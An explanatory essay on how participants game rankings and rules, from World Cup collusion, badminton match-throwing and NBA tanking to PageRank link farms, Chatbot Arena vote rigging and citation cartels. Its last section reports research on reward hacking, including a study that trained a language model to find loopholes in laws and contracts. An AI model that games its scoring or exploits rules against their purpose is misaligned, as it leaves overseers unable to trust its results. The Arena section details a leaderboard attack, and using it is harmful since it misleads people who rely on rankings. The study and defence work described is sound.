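When the school admits the top 200, the applicants' effort cancels out the benefit of 130 places. For the person right at the cut-off, it cancels out the whole benefit of getting in. Liu and colleagues assume that higher scores benefit the school and society, so they treat this effort as improvement. If the test rewards only exam technique, the same effort is wasted, although the school still admits the right people. If the sorting rule didn't limit the number of places, gaming would instead let extra people over the cut-off, and the school would have to raise it to keep the same standard.

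A draw among the top 400 reduces this waste, but it turns away half of the best applicants and lowers the scores of those who get in. The average score of all applicants still rises, because 400 people have a reason to try. Liu and colleagues prove that some randomness can maximize this average. Among policies with a single cut-off, the school itself does best by admitting the top applicants outright. With two cut-offs, the school can also gain from randomness if a few applicants are far more skilled than the rest, because a better chance of admission at the top makes those few compete with each other.

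Randomness also affects who gets into the school. Suppose half of the applicants come from poorly equipped schools and score 20 percent lower for the same skill and effort. Admitting the top 200 gives this group 56 places. Drawing the 200 at random from the top 400 gives it 83, and drawing them from all applicants gives it 100. The equilibrium ranking no longer matches the order of skill, because scores also reflect the difference in schooling. The school can't tell whose score understates their skill, so under a single-cut-off policy it can widen access only by selecting less strictly.

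### A result that suits both teams

In small groups, participants can see exactly what each rival needs, and two of them may want the same result. The best-known example is the 1982 football World Cup match between West Germany and Austria in Gijón, Spain.

The top two teams in their group of four advanced. A win earned two points, and goal difference broke ties on points. Algeria had finished its matches the day before with 4 points and a goal difference of 0. Austria had 4 points and +3, and West Germany had 2 points and +2.

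| Result in Gijón | Teams going through |
|---|---|
| Austria wins, or a draw | Austria and Algeria |
| West Germany wins by one or two goals | West Germany and Austria |
| West Germany wins by three goals | West Germany, with goals scored deciding between Austria and Algeria |
| West Germany wins by four or more goals | West Germany and Algeria |

West Germany scored in the tenth minute. An Austrian equaliser would have eliminated West Germany, and two more German goals would have eliminated Austria, which had scored fewer goals than Algeria. Both teams therefore had more to lose than to gain from an open match. In the second half they mostly passed the ball around, and the score stayed 1–0. Both denied colluding, and FIFA, football's world governing body, found that they had broken no rule. They didn't need an agreement, because each could see from the table what the other wanted.

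Since 1986, the last two matches in each World Cup group have started at the same time, so no team in the group can wait to see what result it needs. But this doesn't help if two teams playing each other already know that a draw will send them both through.

FIFA's first plan for the enlarged 2026 World Cup would have made the problem much worse. It had 16 groups of three, in which one team always rests on the last day. *A new competition format to avoid collusion in three-team sports tournaments* (2023) finds that in groups of three, there is a 50.2 percent probability that some result in the last match guarantees both teams a place in the next round, compared with 12.2 percent in groups of four. FIFA switched to 12 groups of four, and *Increasing competitiveness by imbalanced groups* (2025) suggests that research on collusion may have been the reason.

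However, FIFA also admitted the eight best third-placed teams to fill the 32 places in the next round. These teams come from different groups, which can't all play at once, so teams in the later groups know what result they need. On 27 June 2026, Austria and Algeria drew 3–3 in a match where a draw would send both through and eliminate Iran, which had already played all its group matches.

The goals are poor evidence of a deal. AsiaOne's *Austria and Algeria draw 3-3 at World Cup* (2026) describes Algeria as apparently content to run out the clock at 2–2, but Algeria's captain, Riyad Mahrez, then scored in stoppage time. Austria faced elimination until it equalised moments later. Mahrez's goal didn't clearly help Algeria either, because second place led to a match against Spain, the European champion, and third place to one against Switzerland.

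*Match classification in the last round of four-team round-robin tournaments* (2026) describes a simulation by Medina in which the number of uncompetitive final group games nearly doubled between the 2022 and 2026 formats. The two reasons were the places for third-placed teams and a new tie-breaker, which separates teams with equal points by the results between them before goal difference. This rule can settle a team's position before its last match, however many goals the team then concedes. *On head-to-head results as tie-breaker and consequent opportunities for collusion* (2022) found that even the best order of matches would hardly have reduced the risk of collusion under such a tie-breaker at the 2024 European Championship.

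Under one alternative, only the top two teams in each group, 24 in all, would advance, and the eight best group winners would go straight to the round of 16. No third-placed team would have to wait for results in other groups, but group winners would still compete across groups for the byes.

### Choosing an opponent

The women's badminton doubles at the 2012 London Olympics began with a group stage, from which the top two pairs in each group advanced. The organisers had fixed in advance where each group's winner and runner-up would go in the knockout stage. Pairs that had already qualified could therefore look at the other groups and choose their path by winning or losing. If a pair has a 30 percent chance of beating the opponent it would face as group winner and a 60 percent chance of beating the one it would face as runner-up, losing doubles its chance of reaching the semi-final.

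One of China's two pairs had unexpectedly finished second in its group, so the other, Wang Xiaoli and Yu Yang, could avoid meeting them before the final by losing. Their South Korean opponents didn't want to win either, and the crowd jeered as both sides made elementary mistakes. Another South Korean pair and an Indonesian pair played a similar match that evening. According to the Jamaica Observer's *Badminton boss apologises for match-fixing scandal* (2012), all eight players were accused of trying to avoid compatriots or get easier quarter-final opponents. The Badminton World Federation disqualified them the next morning for "not using one's best efforts to win a match", as BWF's *London 2012* (2012) records.

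The federation kept the groups but added a second draw after the group stage. BWF's *Mechanics of the Olympic Draw* (2016) explains that at Rio the four group winners went into separate quarters of the bracket, and a draw decided which quarter each runner-up joined. The rules for Paris 2024 still included a draw after the group stage.

The federation predicted that the change would "eliminate any player's thoughts about actively trying to lose", according to NBC Sports' *Badminton changes rules after “regrettable spectacle”*. The draw has made the incentive to lose much smaller and rarer, but has not removed it. A group winner now always meets a runner-up, normally the easier opponent, and nobody can choose a particular one. Suppose, though, that the strongest pair in the world has slipped to second place in another group. A pair that wins its own group might have a one-in-three chance of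 drawing them, with a 10 percent chance of beating them and an 80 percent chance of beating any other runner-up. Its overall chance of winning is then about 57 percent. If it has a 60 percent chance against any of the other group winners, it does slightly better by losing and finishing second.

### Formats that cannot rule out losing

A rule is *strategy-proof* if no participant ever gains by misreporting or by deliberately doing worse. Several theorems show that common tournament formats can't be strategy-proof.

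Marc Pauly proved in 2014 that if the top two teams from each of two separate groups go on to a further stage, any format that meets some reasonable requirements will have some pattern of results and strengths in which a team does better by losing. *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* (2021) notes that this result applies to designs like that of recent World Cups. Losing can help because, as the badminton example shows, second place usually leads to a harder opponent, but the organisers can't guarantee that it always will.

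Dmitry Dagaev and Konstantin Sonin (2018) studied several competitions with the same participants, such as a national league and a cup. The prizes are places in another tournament, and a team that wins two places can use only one. As *Misaligned incentives in sports* (2024) summarises the theorem, losing can pay under either of these conditions:

- there are at least two round-robin competitions (in which everyone plays everyone) with places to award; or
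- there is one round-robin competition and at least one knockout competition with places to award, and an unused place doesn't always go to the next team in the round-robin.

A small example meets the second condition. Four clubs play each other twice in a league, and the top two qualify for a European tournament, as does the cup winner. If the cup winner finishes in the league's top two, the losing finalist takes its cup place. City has beaten Town in the cup final, and only their last league match remains.

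| Club | Points | Matches left |
|---|---|---|
| United | 10 | 0 |
| Rovers | 8 | 0 |
| City | 6 | 1, against Town |
| Town | 3 | 1, against City |

Town can qualify only by losing. A win is worth three points. If Town wins, it has 6 points and finishes outside the top two, while City qualifies through the cup. A draw doesn't help Town either. If Town loses, City reaches 9 points and finishes second, which frees the cup place for Town.

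Giving the unused place to the third club in the league removes the problem. Rovers would get it if City won, and Town would have nothing to gain from losing. UEFA, European football's governing body, had this kind of flaw in its entry rules for the Europa League, its second-tier club competition, until the 2014/15 season. Champions League qualification had the same problem between 2016 and 2019, according to *The incentive (in)compatibility of group-based qualification systems* (2018). *Misaligned incentives in sports* finds potentially misaligned incentives in the Champions League rules from 2024.

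*When neither team wants to win* (Csató, 2018) describes a real match in which a draw was at least as good as any other result for both teams, whatever happened elsewhere. The situations studied in this line of work require a second chance to qualify that depends on comparing teams from different groups, as with the third-placed teams in 2026.

These theorems prove that a harmful case can arise, but not how often it does. An organiser who can't make a format strategy-proof can still choose one with few matches that a competitor could benefit from losing.

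### Losing for a better draft pick

The NBA, North America's main professional basketball league, has a harder version of the problem because it deliberately helps weak teams. Teams take turns choosing new players in an annual draft, and a lottery decides the order of the first picks. Until 2026, each of the three worst teams had a 14 percent chance of the first pick, and the chance fell steadily for better teams. *Reducing the Incentive to Tank* (2026) points out that under those rules a win never improved a team's position in the lottery. Losing on purpose to improve that position is called "tanking".

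The Utah Jazz had another reason to lose in the 2025–26 season, because they would keep their pick only if it was among the first eight. The league fined them $500,000 for keeping two of their best players out of the fourth quarter of two games, one of which they won. Utah kept the pick. WTOP's *NBA’s board of governors passes anti-tanking changes to draft lottery* (2026) reports that five teams, including Utah, won less than 18 percent of their games after the All-Star break in February, more teams than in any earlier season.

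Disappointment or injuries can also cause bad results late in a season. But *Quantifying incentive (in)compatibility* cites a study by Fornwagner which found that National Hockey League teams used a concrete strategy to lose after they had been eliminated from the playoffs.

In May 2026, the NBA's team owners approved a new lottery that starts with the 2027 draft. Sixteen teams share 37 lottery balls. The "play-in" in the table is a short series of games for the last playoff places.

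| Finish | Balls per team | Chance of the first pick |
|---|---|---|
| Three worst records | 2 | 5.4% |
| Fourth- to tenth-worst records | 3 | 8.1% |
| Ninth and tenth in each conference | 2 | 5.4% |
| Losers of the play-in games between seventh and eighth | 1 | 2.7% |

A team near the bottom now has a reason to win, because finishing fourth-worst instead of third-worst gives it an extra lottery ball. A team between fourth-worst and tenth-worst gains nothing by losing another game. The league can also reduce a tanking team's lottery odds or change its draft position. Hoops Rumors' *NBA's Board of Governors Approves 3-2-1 Lottery Reform Plan* (2026) lists further rules, including a ban on winning the first pick two years in a row.

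The reform also gives teams near the playoff cutoff a reason to lose. A team that drops from tenth to eleventh in its conference gains a lottery ball, which raises its chance of the first pick from 5.4 to 8.1 percent, but it gives up a chance to reach the playoffs. Many teams would value that chance more, but a team that doubts it would get far in the playoffs may not. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) agrees that the reform removes the incentive to lose as many games as possible, but objects that the plan depends heavily on the league's power to punish tanking and that the league hasn't defined what it will punish.

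The first season under the new rules began in October 2026, so there is little evidence yet. *The Zone of Shame consumes all* (Ziller, 2026) counted seven teams on pace for 25 wins or fewer a quarter of the way through the season. There were also seven at about that point a year earlier, including five of the same teams. This doesn't mean the reform has failed, because some teams are simply bad. The Ringer's *Silver Linings for the NBA's Most Miserable Teams* (2026) found nine teams clearly worse than the rest in November, when none had a lottery-related reason to tank. The months after the All-Star break will be a better test, because that is when losing became so common the year before.

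### What a new schedule cannot fix

The schedule in Gijón and the bracket in London created their incentives by accident. Nobody wanted West Germany to know the result of Algeria's last match before its own match, or a badminton pair to choose its opponent, so the organisers could remove most of the incentive without giving up anything they valued. The same is true of the incentive created by an unused cup place.

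Teams have an incentive to tank, or lose on purpose, because the NBA uses losses to identify the weak teams it wants to help through the draft. If one more loss brings more help, a team that cares enough about the draft will want that loss, whatever the schedule. Under the old lottery, for example, falling from fifth-worst to fourth-worst raised a team's chance of the first pick from 10.5 to 12.5 percent.

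Equal chances for the ten worst teams would remove this incentive among them, but the worst team would then get no more help than the tenth-worst. The NBA went further, cutting its worst team's chance of the first pick from 14 percent to 5.4 percent and letting that team fall as far as twelfth instead of fifth. The change is meant to deter deliberate losing, but it also reduces the help for a team that finishes last while trying to win.

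Some proposals would keep helping weak teams by having losses improve a team's draft position until a certain date and wins improve it afterwards. Weak teams would build up an advantage early in the season, but a team that knows the date could lose deliberately before it and try to win after it. *Reducing the Incentive to Tank* therefore proposes keeping teams uncertain about the date. If a win after the date is worth as much as a loss before it, a team still benefits from losing until it thinks the date has more likely passed than not, and should try to win from then on.

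## Rankings built from participants' own votes, links and citations

In many rankings, the participants or people they can recruit supply the data. These rankings have no equivalent of the officials who record the score when a basketball team loses on purpose. Search engines rank web pages partly by the links other people place, universities rise when academics cite their papers, and AI models climb Chatbot Arena when visitors vote for them.

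### One false vote among three candidates

Even a voter with one vote and no accomplices can have a reason to lie. Suppose seven judges choose between A, B and C. The candidate with the most votes wins, and ties go to whoever comes first in the alphabet. Three judges favour A, three favour B, and the seventh prefers C to B and B to A. If everyone votes honestly, A and B tie and A wins, which is the seventh judge's worst result. By voting for B, the seventh judge gets their second choice instead.

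Changing how votes are counted can't remove the problem, as the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in 1973 and 1975. Their theorem covers any rule that picks one winner from voters' rankings of the candidates without using chance. If voters may rank the candidates in any order, and at least three candidates could win under some combination of ballots, the rule is strategy-proof (no voter can ever gain by misreporting their ranking) only if it is a dictatorship, in which one particular voter's first choice always wins.

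Relaxing a condition can make voting strategy-proof. With only two candidates, majority voting is strategy-proof, because a vote for the less preferred candidate can only help that candidate. If the options lie on a line, such as possible budgets, and all voters prefer amounts closer to their own ideal, choosing the median of the ideals they report is also strategy-proof. Someone who wants more than the median can't raise it by exaggerating, because they are already above it. The organiser can also draw one ballot at random and elect its first choice. Nobody has a reason to lie under this rule, but a candidate with 10 percent support has a 10 percent chance of winning.

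As with the theorems about tournaments, the harmful case may be rare. The seventh judge gains only if the other six are evenly split, and has to know or guess that they are. The theorem also assumes a fixed number of voters, but a participant online can often create more.

### How extra pages raise a page's standing

PageRank, Google's original rule for ranking web pages, treats a link as a vote and gives more weight to votes from pages that have a high standing themselves. In one common version,

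standing of a page = 0.15 + 0.85 × (sum of the shares it receives from pages that link to it)

where each page divides its own standing equally among the pages it links to. Every page therefore gets 0.15 just for existing.

Suppose pages A and B link to each other, C links to A, and no page links to C. C's owner then removes the link to A, creates extra pages that link to C, and links C back to all of them.

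| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.46 | 1.39 | 0.15 |
| C has one extra page | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C has two extra pages | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.46 |
| C has ten extra pages | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.14 |

The first extra page is enough for a tie, partly because A and B lose the benefit of C's link. After that, each page adds 0.46 to C's standing. Each page starts with a free 0.15, of which 0.13 reaches C after the 15 percent deduction. The rest comes from the loop. C sends 85 percent of its standing to the extra pages, which send back 85 percent of what they receive, so 72 percent returns to C and the cycle repeats. The loop multiplies whatever enters it by 3.6. To match a page with a standing of 100, C's owner would need 217 extra pages, which a program can create very quickly. Search engineers call such a network a link farm, and computer scientists call fake identities in general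 *sybils*.

In 2005 the researchers Alice Cheng and Eric Friedman proved that no *symmetric* rule, PageRank included, can resist fake identities if it ranks some pages above others. A rule is symmetric if it depends only on the pattern of links and not on which page is which. Suppose the owner of a low-ranked page copies every page and link in the network. The copy of the top page has the same pattern of links as the original, so a symmetric rule must give both the same score, and the owner now controls a page that ties for first place. Copying the whole web is impractical, but as the table shows, an attacker may need far less.

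### Starting from trusted pages

A rule can escape this result by treating some participants differently from the start. If only A, which a human reviewer has checked, gets a free share of standing, C's link farm doesn't help C, because its pages have no standing to pass on. In 2004, researchers at Stanford University and Yahoo proposed TrustRank, a version of PageRank along these lines.

This doesn't entirely remove the benefit of extra pages. If B's owner gives C a genuine link, C's loop can still multiply the standing C receives from that link by 3.6. Cheng and Friedman showed that a different rule closes this gap too. It scores each page by the strongest single chain of links leading to it from a trusted page, and a chain gets weaker with every step. Extra pages behind C can't strengthen a chain that leads to C. C also can't overtake a higher page by deleting its own links, because any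 chain through C is weaker than C's own score, so the higher page's score must come from a chain that doesn't pass through C.

This protection has drawbacks. A page with a thousand independent recommendations scores no better than a page with one equally strong chain of recommendations. Someone also has to choose the trusted pages, and an excellent new page scores zero until a chain from one of them reaches it.

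### When the candidates are also the voters

When members of a learned society vote on which of them should receive a prize, a member who wants it has a reason to vote for somebody with no chance rather than for the strongest rival. Students in the envelope-stuffing experiment similarly marked down the colleagues they were competing with.

A rule is *impartial* if nobody's vote affects whether that person wins. Members who care only about winning then have no reason to vote dishonestly. Forbidding people to vote for themselves isn't enough to make a rule impartial, because they can still help themselves by withholding votes from rivals.

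Noga Alon, Felix Fischer, Ariel Procaccia and Moshe Tennenholtz showed in 2011 how much accuracy a rule can lose by being impartial, meaning that no member's vote affects whether that member wins. Suppose each member can approve any number of others, and Ana and Bruno approve each other while nobody else approves anyone. A sensible rule picks one of the two, say Ana. If Bruno then withdraws his approval of her, an impartial rule still can't pick him, even though he is now the only member with any approval. An impartial rule that doesn't use chance can therefore choose someone with no support over someone who has some.

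The society can do better by randomly dividing its members into two groups and letting the first choose a winner from the second, so that nobody is both a voter and a candidate. Suppose the most popular member has 12 approvals. That member is in the second group half of the time, and on average half of the 12 supporters are in the first. The winner therefore has at least 3 approvals on average, a quarter of the maximum. In 2014 Fischer and Max Klimm raised the guarantee to a half, which is the best any impartial rule can do when there is one winner. The loss is smaller when the society selects many people at once.

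Ron Holzman and Hervé Moulin found a related limit in 2013 for prizes where each member of a group nominates one other member. An impartial rule that doesn't use chance can't both guarantee the prize to anyone whom all the others nominate and deny it to anyone whom nobody nominates.

Impartial rules also don't prevent participants from trading votes. Ana can vote for Bruno this year in return for his vote next year. Some university rankings face this problem because they ask academics to judge institutions that compete with their own. In Times Higher Education's *World University Rankings 2027* (2026), a survey of academics supplies 33 percent of a university's total score. Since 2024 the publisher has also considered how many different institutions a university's votes come from, which should make votes from its own staff or a few partners count for less.

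### Rigging votes on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to Chatbot Arena aren't competing with the models they judge, but a model's maker could pay people to vote for it or write a program that does so. This is harder because visitors learn the names of the two models only after they vote. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed how to identify a model from its answers. They collected 50 answers to each of many prompts from 22 models and trained simple classifiers on how often each word appeared. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers recognised a given model more than 95 percent of the time.

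A company promoting its own model can recognise the model's output more easily, because it can keep a record of everything the model writes or add a hidden watermark. Image models are recognisable too. In *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025) were about 87 percent accurate at identifying which of 19 models had made a picture, without choosing the prompt.

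Huang, Nasr and colleagues then simulated an attack by adding false votes to a record of about 1.7 million real ones. The attacker votes only when the classifier detects the target model. Arena picks the two models in each contest at random, so the target rarely appears, and the attacker has to go through many more contests than it votes in.

| Goal | False votes | Contests |
|---|---|---|
| Push the top model down to second | 557 | 35,000 |
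| Lift the second model to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Lift the fifth model to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| Lift the 129th model to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

A newly released model would need fewer contests, because Arena shows new models more often.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found a way to promote a model by also rigging contests between other models. Arena estimates all the scores together, so a vote between two models can change the position of a third. Suppose models T and X have split 100 contests evenly, X and Y have done the same, and T and Y have never met, so all three have the same score. If an attacker then adds 50 false votes for X against Y, X will have beaten Y twice as often as it has lost, which puts X 120 points ahead on Arena's scale. T is still level with X, so it also moves 120 points ahead of Y, though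 no false vote involved T.

In simulations where the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 false votes cast with this method raised a model by about 10 places on average, while the simpler attack gained 4 places in the same number of contests. This method still raised one model by 5 or 6 places when that model never appeared in the attacker's contests. These models were not near the top, where overtaking may be harder. In a more realistic simulation with 25 models and imperfect recognition, this method gained an average of about 5 places for an attacker who had Arena's past votes and about 3 for one who had only the public scores. The simpler attack gained less than 2, even with perfect recognition.

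When Huang, Nasr and colleagues published their study in January 2025, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard. Both groups had worked offline and warned Arena in advance.

### A few votes can decide first place

A few hundred votes out of 1.7 million can affect the ranking because neighbouring models often have nearly equal scores. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested how fragile the order is without an attacker by searching for the most influential votes, removing them and recalculating the scores. Removing 0.003 percent of the votes, or about two in every 60,000, changed the top model on Chatbot Arena.

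Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, extended the test to adding and reversing votes. In a set of 57,477 Arena votes, the top model changed after they removed 5 votes, reversed 3 or added 9. Fewer might be enough, because their search doesn't always find the smallest number. Nine added votes changed the leader even when the higher-rated model won every new contest, so the choice of which models to compare can change the leader without any unexpected votes.

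An attacker on Arena couldn't do this with nine votes, because visitors can't choose the pair of models and the full record is about thirty times larger. Random changes also have much less effect. When Oyarhoseini and colleagues tested the whole ranking, 30 randomly chosen changes hardly affected the order.

Some rankings are less sensitive to the removal of a few votes. On MT-Bench, where experts compare answers to carefully written questions, the leader changed only after 92 of 3,355 votes were removed. Huang, Shen and colleagues think this is because of the experts and the questions, but a wider gap between the top models would also make the leader harder to displace.

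The fragility matters less if readers treat close scores as ties. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also found that putting one model ahead of another by more than the margin of error took, on average, 13 times as many changes. Times Higher Education gives exact positions only to the top 300 universities in its ranking and places the rest in bands, because the differences between their scores are not statistically significant. Bands remove most of the reward for a small gain, except at the edge of a band.

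### Defences and how attackers adapt

Without defences, an attacker's main cost is training the classifiers, which Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate at about $440. At the time of the study, Arena already blocked bots and limited how fast a user could vote, and it was adding logins and tests to check that visitors were human. These measures make fake identities more expensive. For example, if each account could take part in 100 contests, an attacker would need 350 accounts to push the top model down to second.

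Arena could also reject prompts that somebody has already used. Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that preparing a classifier for a new prompt costs about $2.20, which would bring the cost of 35,000 contests to $77,000. But an attacker would pay that much only if every prompt needed its own classifier. Min and colleagues trained a single larger classifier that picked the right model out of 25 about 79 percent of the time on prompts it had never seen. An attacker with a similar classifier would avoid most of the extra cost.

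Arena can also look for suspicious voting. Min and colleagues simulated a rule that ignores a user's next 200 votes after 100 identical choices in a row. Against an attacker who abstains whenever the target is absent, the rule removed about 80 percent of the gain. The attacker can respond by voting at random in those contests. A statistical comparison with normal voters catches random voting, but not an attacker who follows the public ranking instead. For the more efficient attack, mixing in about 20 percent normal votes cut the detection rate to 20 percent and reduced the gain by less than 15 percent.

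Huang, Nasr and colleagues propose a way to detect attackers who base their votes on the public ranking. Arena would add random errors to the scores it publishes, so that anyone whose votes followed the wrong order would stand out. Larger errors would expose more attackers but make the published ranking less accurate.

Another defence is to discard unlikely votes. When Min and colleagues dropped every vote for a model that had less than a 30 percent chance of winning, the gain from the more efficient attack fell from about 10 places to 6 or 7. But this defence also discards honest votes. If visitors prefer the weaker model a quarter of the time, the filter removes all those votes, and the stronger model appears to win every time.

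None of these defences stops a company willing to hire enough real people. Huang, Nasr and colleagues consider complete prevention almost impossible and aim to make the attack expensive.

### Citations in university rankings

Citations also work like votes that academics cast in their own papers. Times Higher Education bases 30 percent of a university's score on citations. Half of that comes from the average number of citations per paper, adjusted for subject. Another 5 percentage points depend on how many papers are among the most cited 10 percent in the world, so a few arranged citations can be especially valuable for a paper just below that cutoff.

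A study that recalculated university rankings to account for self-citations and retracted papers suggests that some positions depend heavily on questionable citations. According to Times Higher Education's *China ‘marked down’ in scholar’s retraction-adjusted rankings*, several mid-sized universities were at the very top before the adjustments, most in Saudi Arabia and some in Egypt, India and the United Arab Emirates. Almost all of them lost those positions afterwards, and some ended up with negative scores. The study also adjusted for citations linked to journals that the publication database Scopus had stopped covering. China and India each had 12 of the 100 universities most affected by this adjustment. These figures can't prove intent, since a university may have a high self-citation rate because it leads a small field.

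Future Campus' *The Year Ahead in Global Rankings* reports that another ranking, SCImago, has already marked 61 universities as integrity risks for self-citation above 25 percent and self-referencing above 15 percent. SCImago may remove them from future editions. Self-citation usually means the share of citations to a university's papers that come from its own papers, and self-referencing the share of its papers' references that cite its own work.

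Times Higher Education had argued against removing all self-citations. Baty (2025), in *Protecting the integrity of university rankings*, explained that researchers often build on their own earlier results, especially in new fields. Times Higher Education has also pointed to a 1986 paper on training neural networks by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, which has only four references, one of them to work by the same three people. The example is a good argument against removing every self-citation but a weak one against limiting them, because the paper owes its reputation to the many citations it received from others.

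Times Higher Education's *Metric modifications will help maintain rankings quality* (2026) announced a cap on self-citations for the 2028 edition and a change to the research quality measures.

### What a cap stops and what it leaves

Suppose a university's papers receive 6,000 citations from other universities and 4,000 from its own staff. If the cap limits self-citations to 20 percent of the citations counted, only 1,500 of the 4,000 count. But its staff can replace the other 2,500 by agreeing with another university in the same position that each will cite the other's papers 2,500 times.

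| | Citations from others | Self-citations counted | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10 |
| Cap of 20 percent | 6,000 | 1,500 | 7.5 |
| Cap, after the exchange | 8,500 | 1,500 | 10 |

The cap limits how much a university can raise its score by citing itself, which is the easiest kind of citation gaming. To raise it further, the university needs a partner it can trust to cite it in return, and more people then know about the scheme. The cap also takes credit away from honest groups that exceed it because few others work on their subject.

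The publisher can look for pairs of universities that cite each other unusually often, but genuine collaborators do this too. Three universities can also cite in a circle, so that no two of them cite each other. Baty acknowledges that citation cartels exist and points to "research influence", a measure that has the same basic structure as PageRank and gives more weight to citations from important papers. Members of a circle could still raise one another's importance, however, and research influence makes up only 5 percent of the total score, compared with 15 percent for average citations.

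Getting fake papers counted is harder than creating web pages, because Times Higher Education counts only publications in Scopus and excludes retracted papers and discontinued journals. Scopus's selection in effect determines which participants are trusted, but it offers little protection against established researchers who sell their affiliation. The study of adjusted rankings criticised scientists who work elsewhere but list a Saudi university on their papers in return for large bonuses. Citations to those papers can be genuine and come from other institutions, so a cap on self-citations would not affect them.

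## AI systems that search for loopholes

An AI system can find a way round a rule without knowing the rule's purpose. It needs only a score, a large number of attempts and a procedure that keeps whatever scored well. By contrast, a teacher who raises a failing paper to a pass knows what the exam is for and has a reason to get round it.

*Reinforcement learning*, a standard way of training AI models, is such a procedure. The model produces several answers to a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Suppose one answer in a thousand exploits a flaw in the scoring. A person who tries ten ideas has about a 1 percent chance of finding the flaw. A training run that tries 5,000 has a chance of more than 99 percent, and once it finds the flaw, training makes similar answers more common.

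When an AI system gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend, researchers call it *reward hacking*. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that choosing a better score can rarely rule it out entirely.

People often leave a loophole alone for reasons that have nothing to do with the rule. The teacher in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model does some good teaching without a bonus because she cares about her pupils. Looking for loopholes also takes time, and colleagues may notice. An AI system in training loses almost nothing when an attempt fails, and only training can give it a tendency to respect a rule's purpose. Developers try to instill that tendency, with uneven results.

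### Real rules with the amendments taken out

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model trained in this way would also find loopholes in laws and contracts. They built 72 simulated institutions. For 32 of them, they took real rules in areas such as insider trading, bankruptcy and drug patents, and removed the amendments that had closed loopholes. Those amendments served as the answer key. Another 20 were invented institutions with a planted loophole, and the last 20 were versions of those set in fictional worlds.

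The model in training was Qwen3-30B-A3B, from the Chinese company Alibaba. It saw the text of the rule, the points for each outcome, and a list of *patches*, which are added clauses that each forbid one known strategy. It didn't see how the simulation worked. Nobody told it to look for loopholes, only to write a plan that would score well. Each round went as follows:

1. The model writes a group of plans in ordinary language.
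2. A second model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, translates each plan into actions from a fixed list, works out their consequences and calculates a score.
3. A plan that violates a patch earns nothing. Any other plan earns 0.5, or 1 if it beats the best score so far, plus up to 1 more for its rank within the group.
4. The training makes plans with above-average rewards more likely.
5. Each loophole that worked becomes a new patch, which the model sees in the next round.

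Suppose the best score so far is 100 and the model writes four plans. One violates a patch and earns a reward of 0. The others score 80, 95 and 130, and earn 0.5 (0.5 + 0), 1 (0.5 + 0.5) and 2 (1 + 1). The average reward is 0.875, so training makes the plans that scored 95 and 130 more likely and the other two less likely. The calculation doesn't include the rule's purpose. A loophole that worked once is patched and earns nothing the next time, so the model has to keep searching for new ones.

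After ten rounds, the model had rediscovered 61 percent of the historical amendments, meaning that it had found a plan exploiting the weakness each one closed. Of its plans, 91 percent matched an amendment. The table compares these results with three searches that had the same number of attempts but never changed the model.

| Method | Amendments rediscovered | Plans matching an amendment |
|---|---|---|
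| Write all plans at once | 54% | 84% |
| Prompt repeatedly, adding patches | 43% | 79% |
| Combine and mutate earlier plans | 53% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61% | 91% |

Training therefore added about 7 percentage points to what the same model could do without training by writing many plans. The untrained model may have done well partly because it had read about these loopholes, which news reports, forums and policy documents describe. But it can't have read about the fictional worlds, where it still found 61 percent of the planted weaknesses.

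Training had no such advantage on the invented rules. With training, the search found 52 percent of the weaknesses in each set, no more than the best untrained search in the first and 8 points less than the best in the second. Liu, Mou and colleagues explain that each invented rule has one concentrated loophole, so a search that keeps adapting has little left to find. They also report that a model trained only on the real rules scored over 15 points higher on the invented rules than a model trained directly on them. This suggests that the model had learned something general about finding loopholes. But the figure is for the best of several saved versions of the model, so some of it may be luck.

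### A cheap ticket and a drug patent

One of the real rules was an airline's contract with its passengers. The simulated traveller earned points for every dollar saved and for arriving safely, and lost points if the airline imposed a penalty. The model's plan combined several ways of exploiting differences between the price of a ticket and the price of the flights a traveller actually wants, and included precautions against being noticed. It used only arrangements that exist in the industry, and it matched nine of the ten amendments in the answer key.

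A plan that mentions many tactics will match many amendments, even if those tactics wouldn't work together at a check-in desk. Gemini 3 Flash also judged the matches, and Liu, Mou and colleagues acknowledge that it may give broad plans too much credit. When they checked it on 100 pairs of plans and amendments, it agreed with the human verdict on 93. That is a good result, given that the two people who first labelled the pairs agreed with each other on only 83.

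For drug patents, the order in which the patches were discovered resembled the history of American reform. The first patch matched a 2003 reform that limited how often a patent holder could delay a cheaper competitor. The next patches restricted payments to competitors for staying out of the market, payments that the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenge in 2013. Later patches resembled bills that Congress has debated but not passed. This is one selected case, and the training data of a model released in 2025 could have covered all of these reforms.

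### Penalties, self-criticism and patches

Liu, Mou and colleagues multiplied the penalties in the scoring by factors from 0 to 20 and left the gains unchanged. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but hardly changed how many the model eventually found.

A likely reason is that a penalty applies only when something goes visibly wrong, such as a suspended account. Suppose one loophole gains 50 points but has a 5 percent chance of a 100-point penalty, while another gains 40 points and stays within the letter of the rule. The first is worth 45 points on average, so it is the better choice. With a penalty 20 times as large, the first is worth −50 points on average, and the better choice is the second loophole, which the penalty doesn't affect.

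Changing the training itself didn't help much either. On three of the rules, the model rediscovered 70 percent of the amendments when no defence was used, and 57 percent under the most effective setting, which made its plans less varied. That setting presumably also makes it harder for the model to find good plans that don't exploit loopholes.

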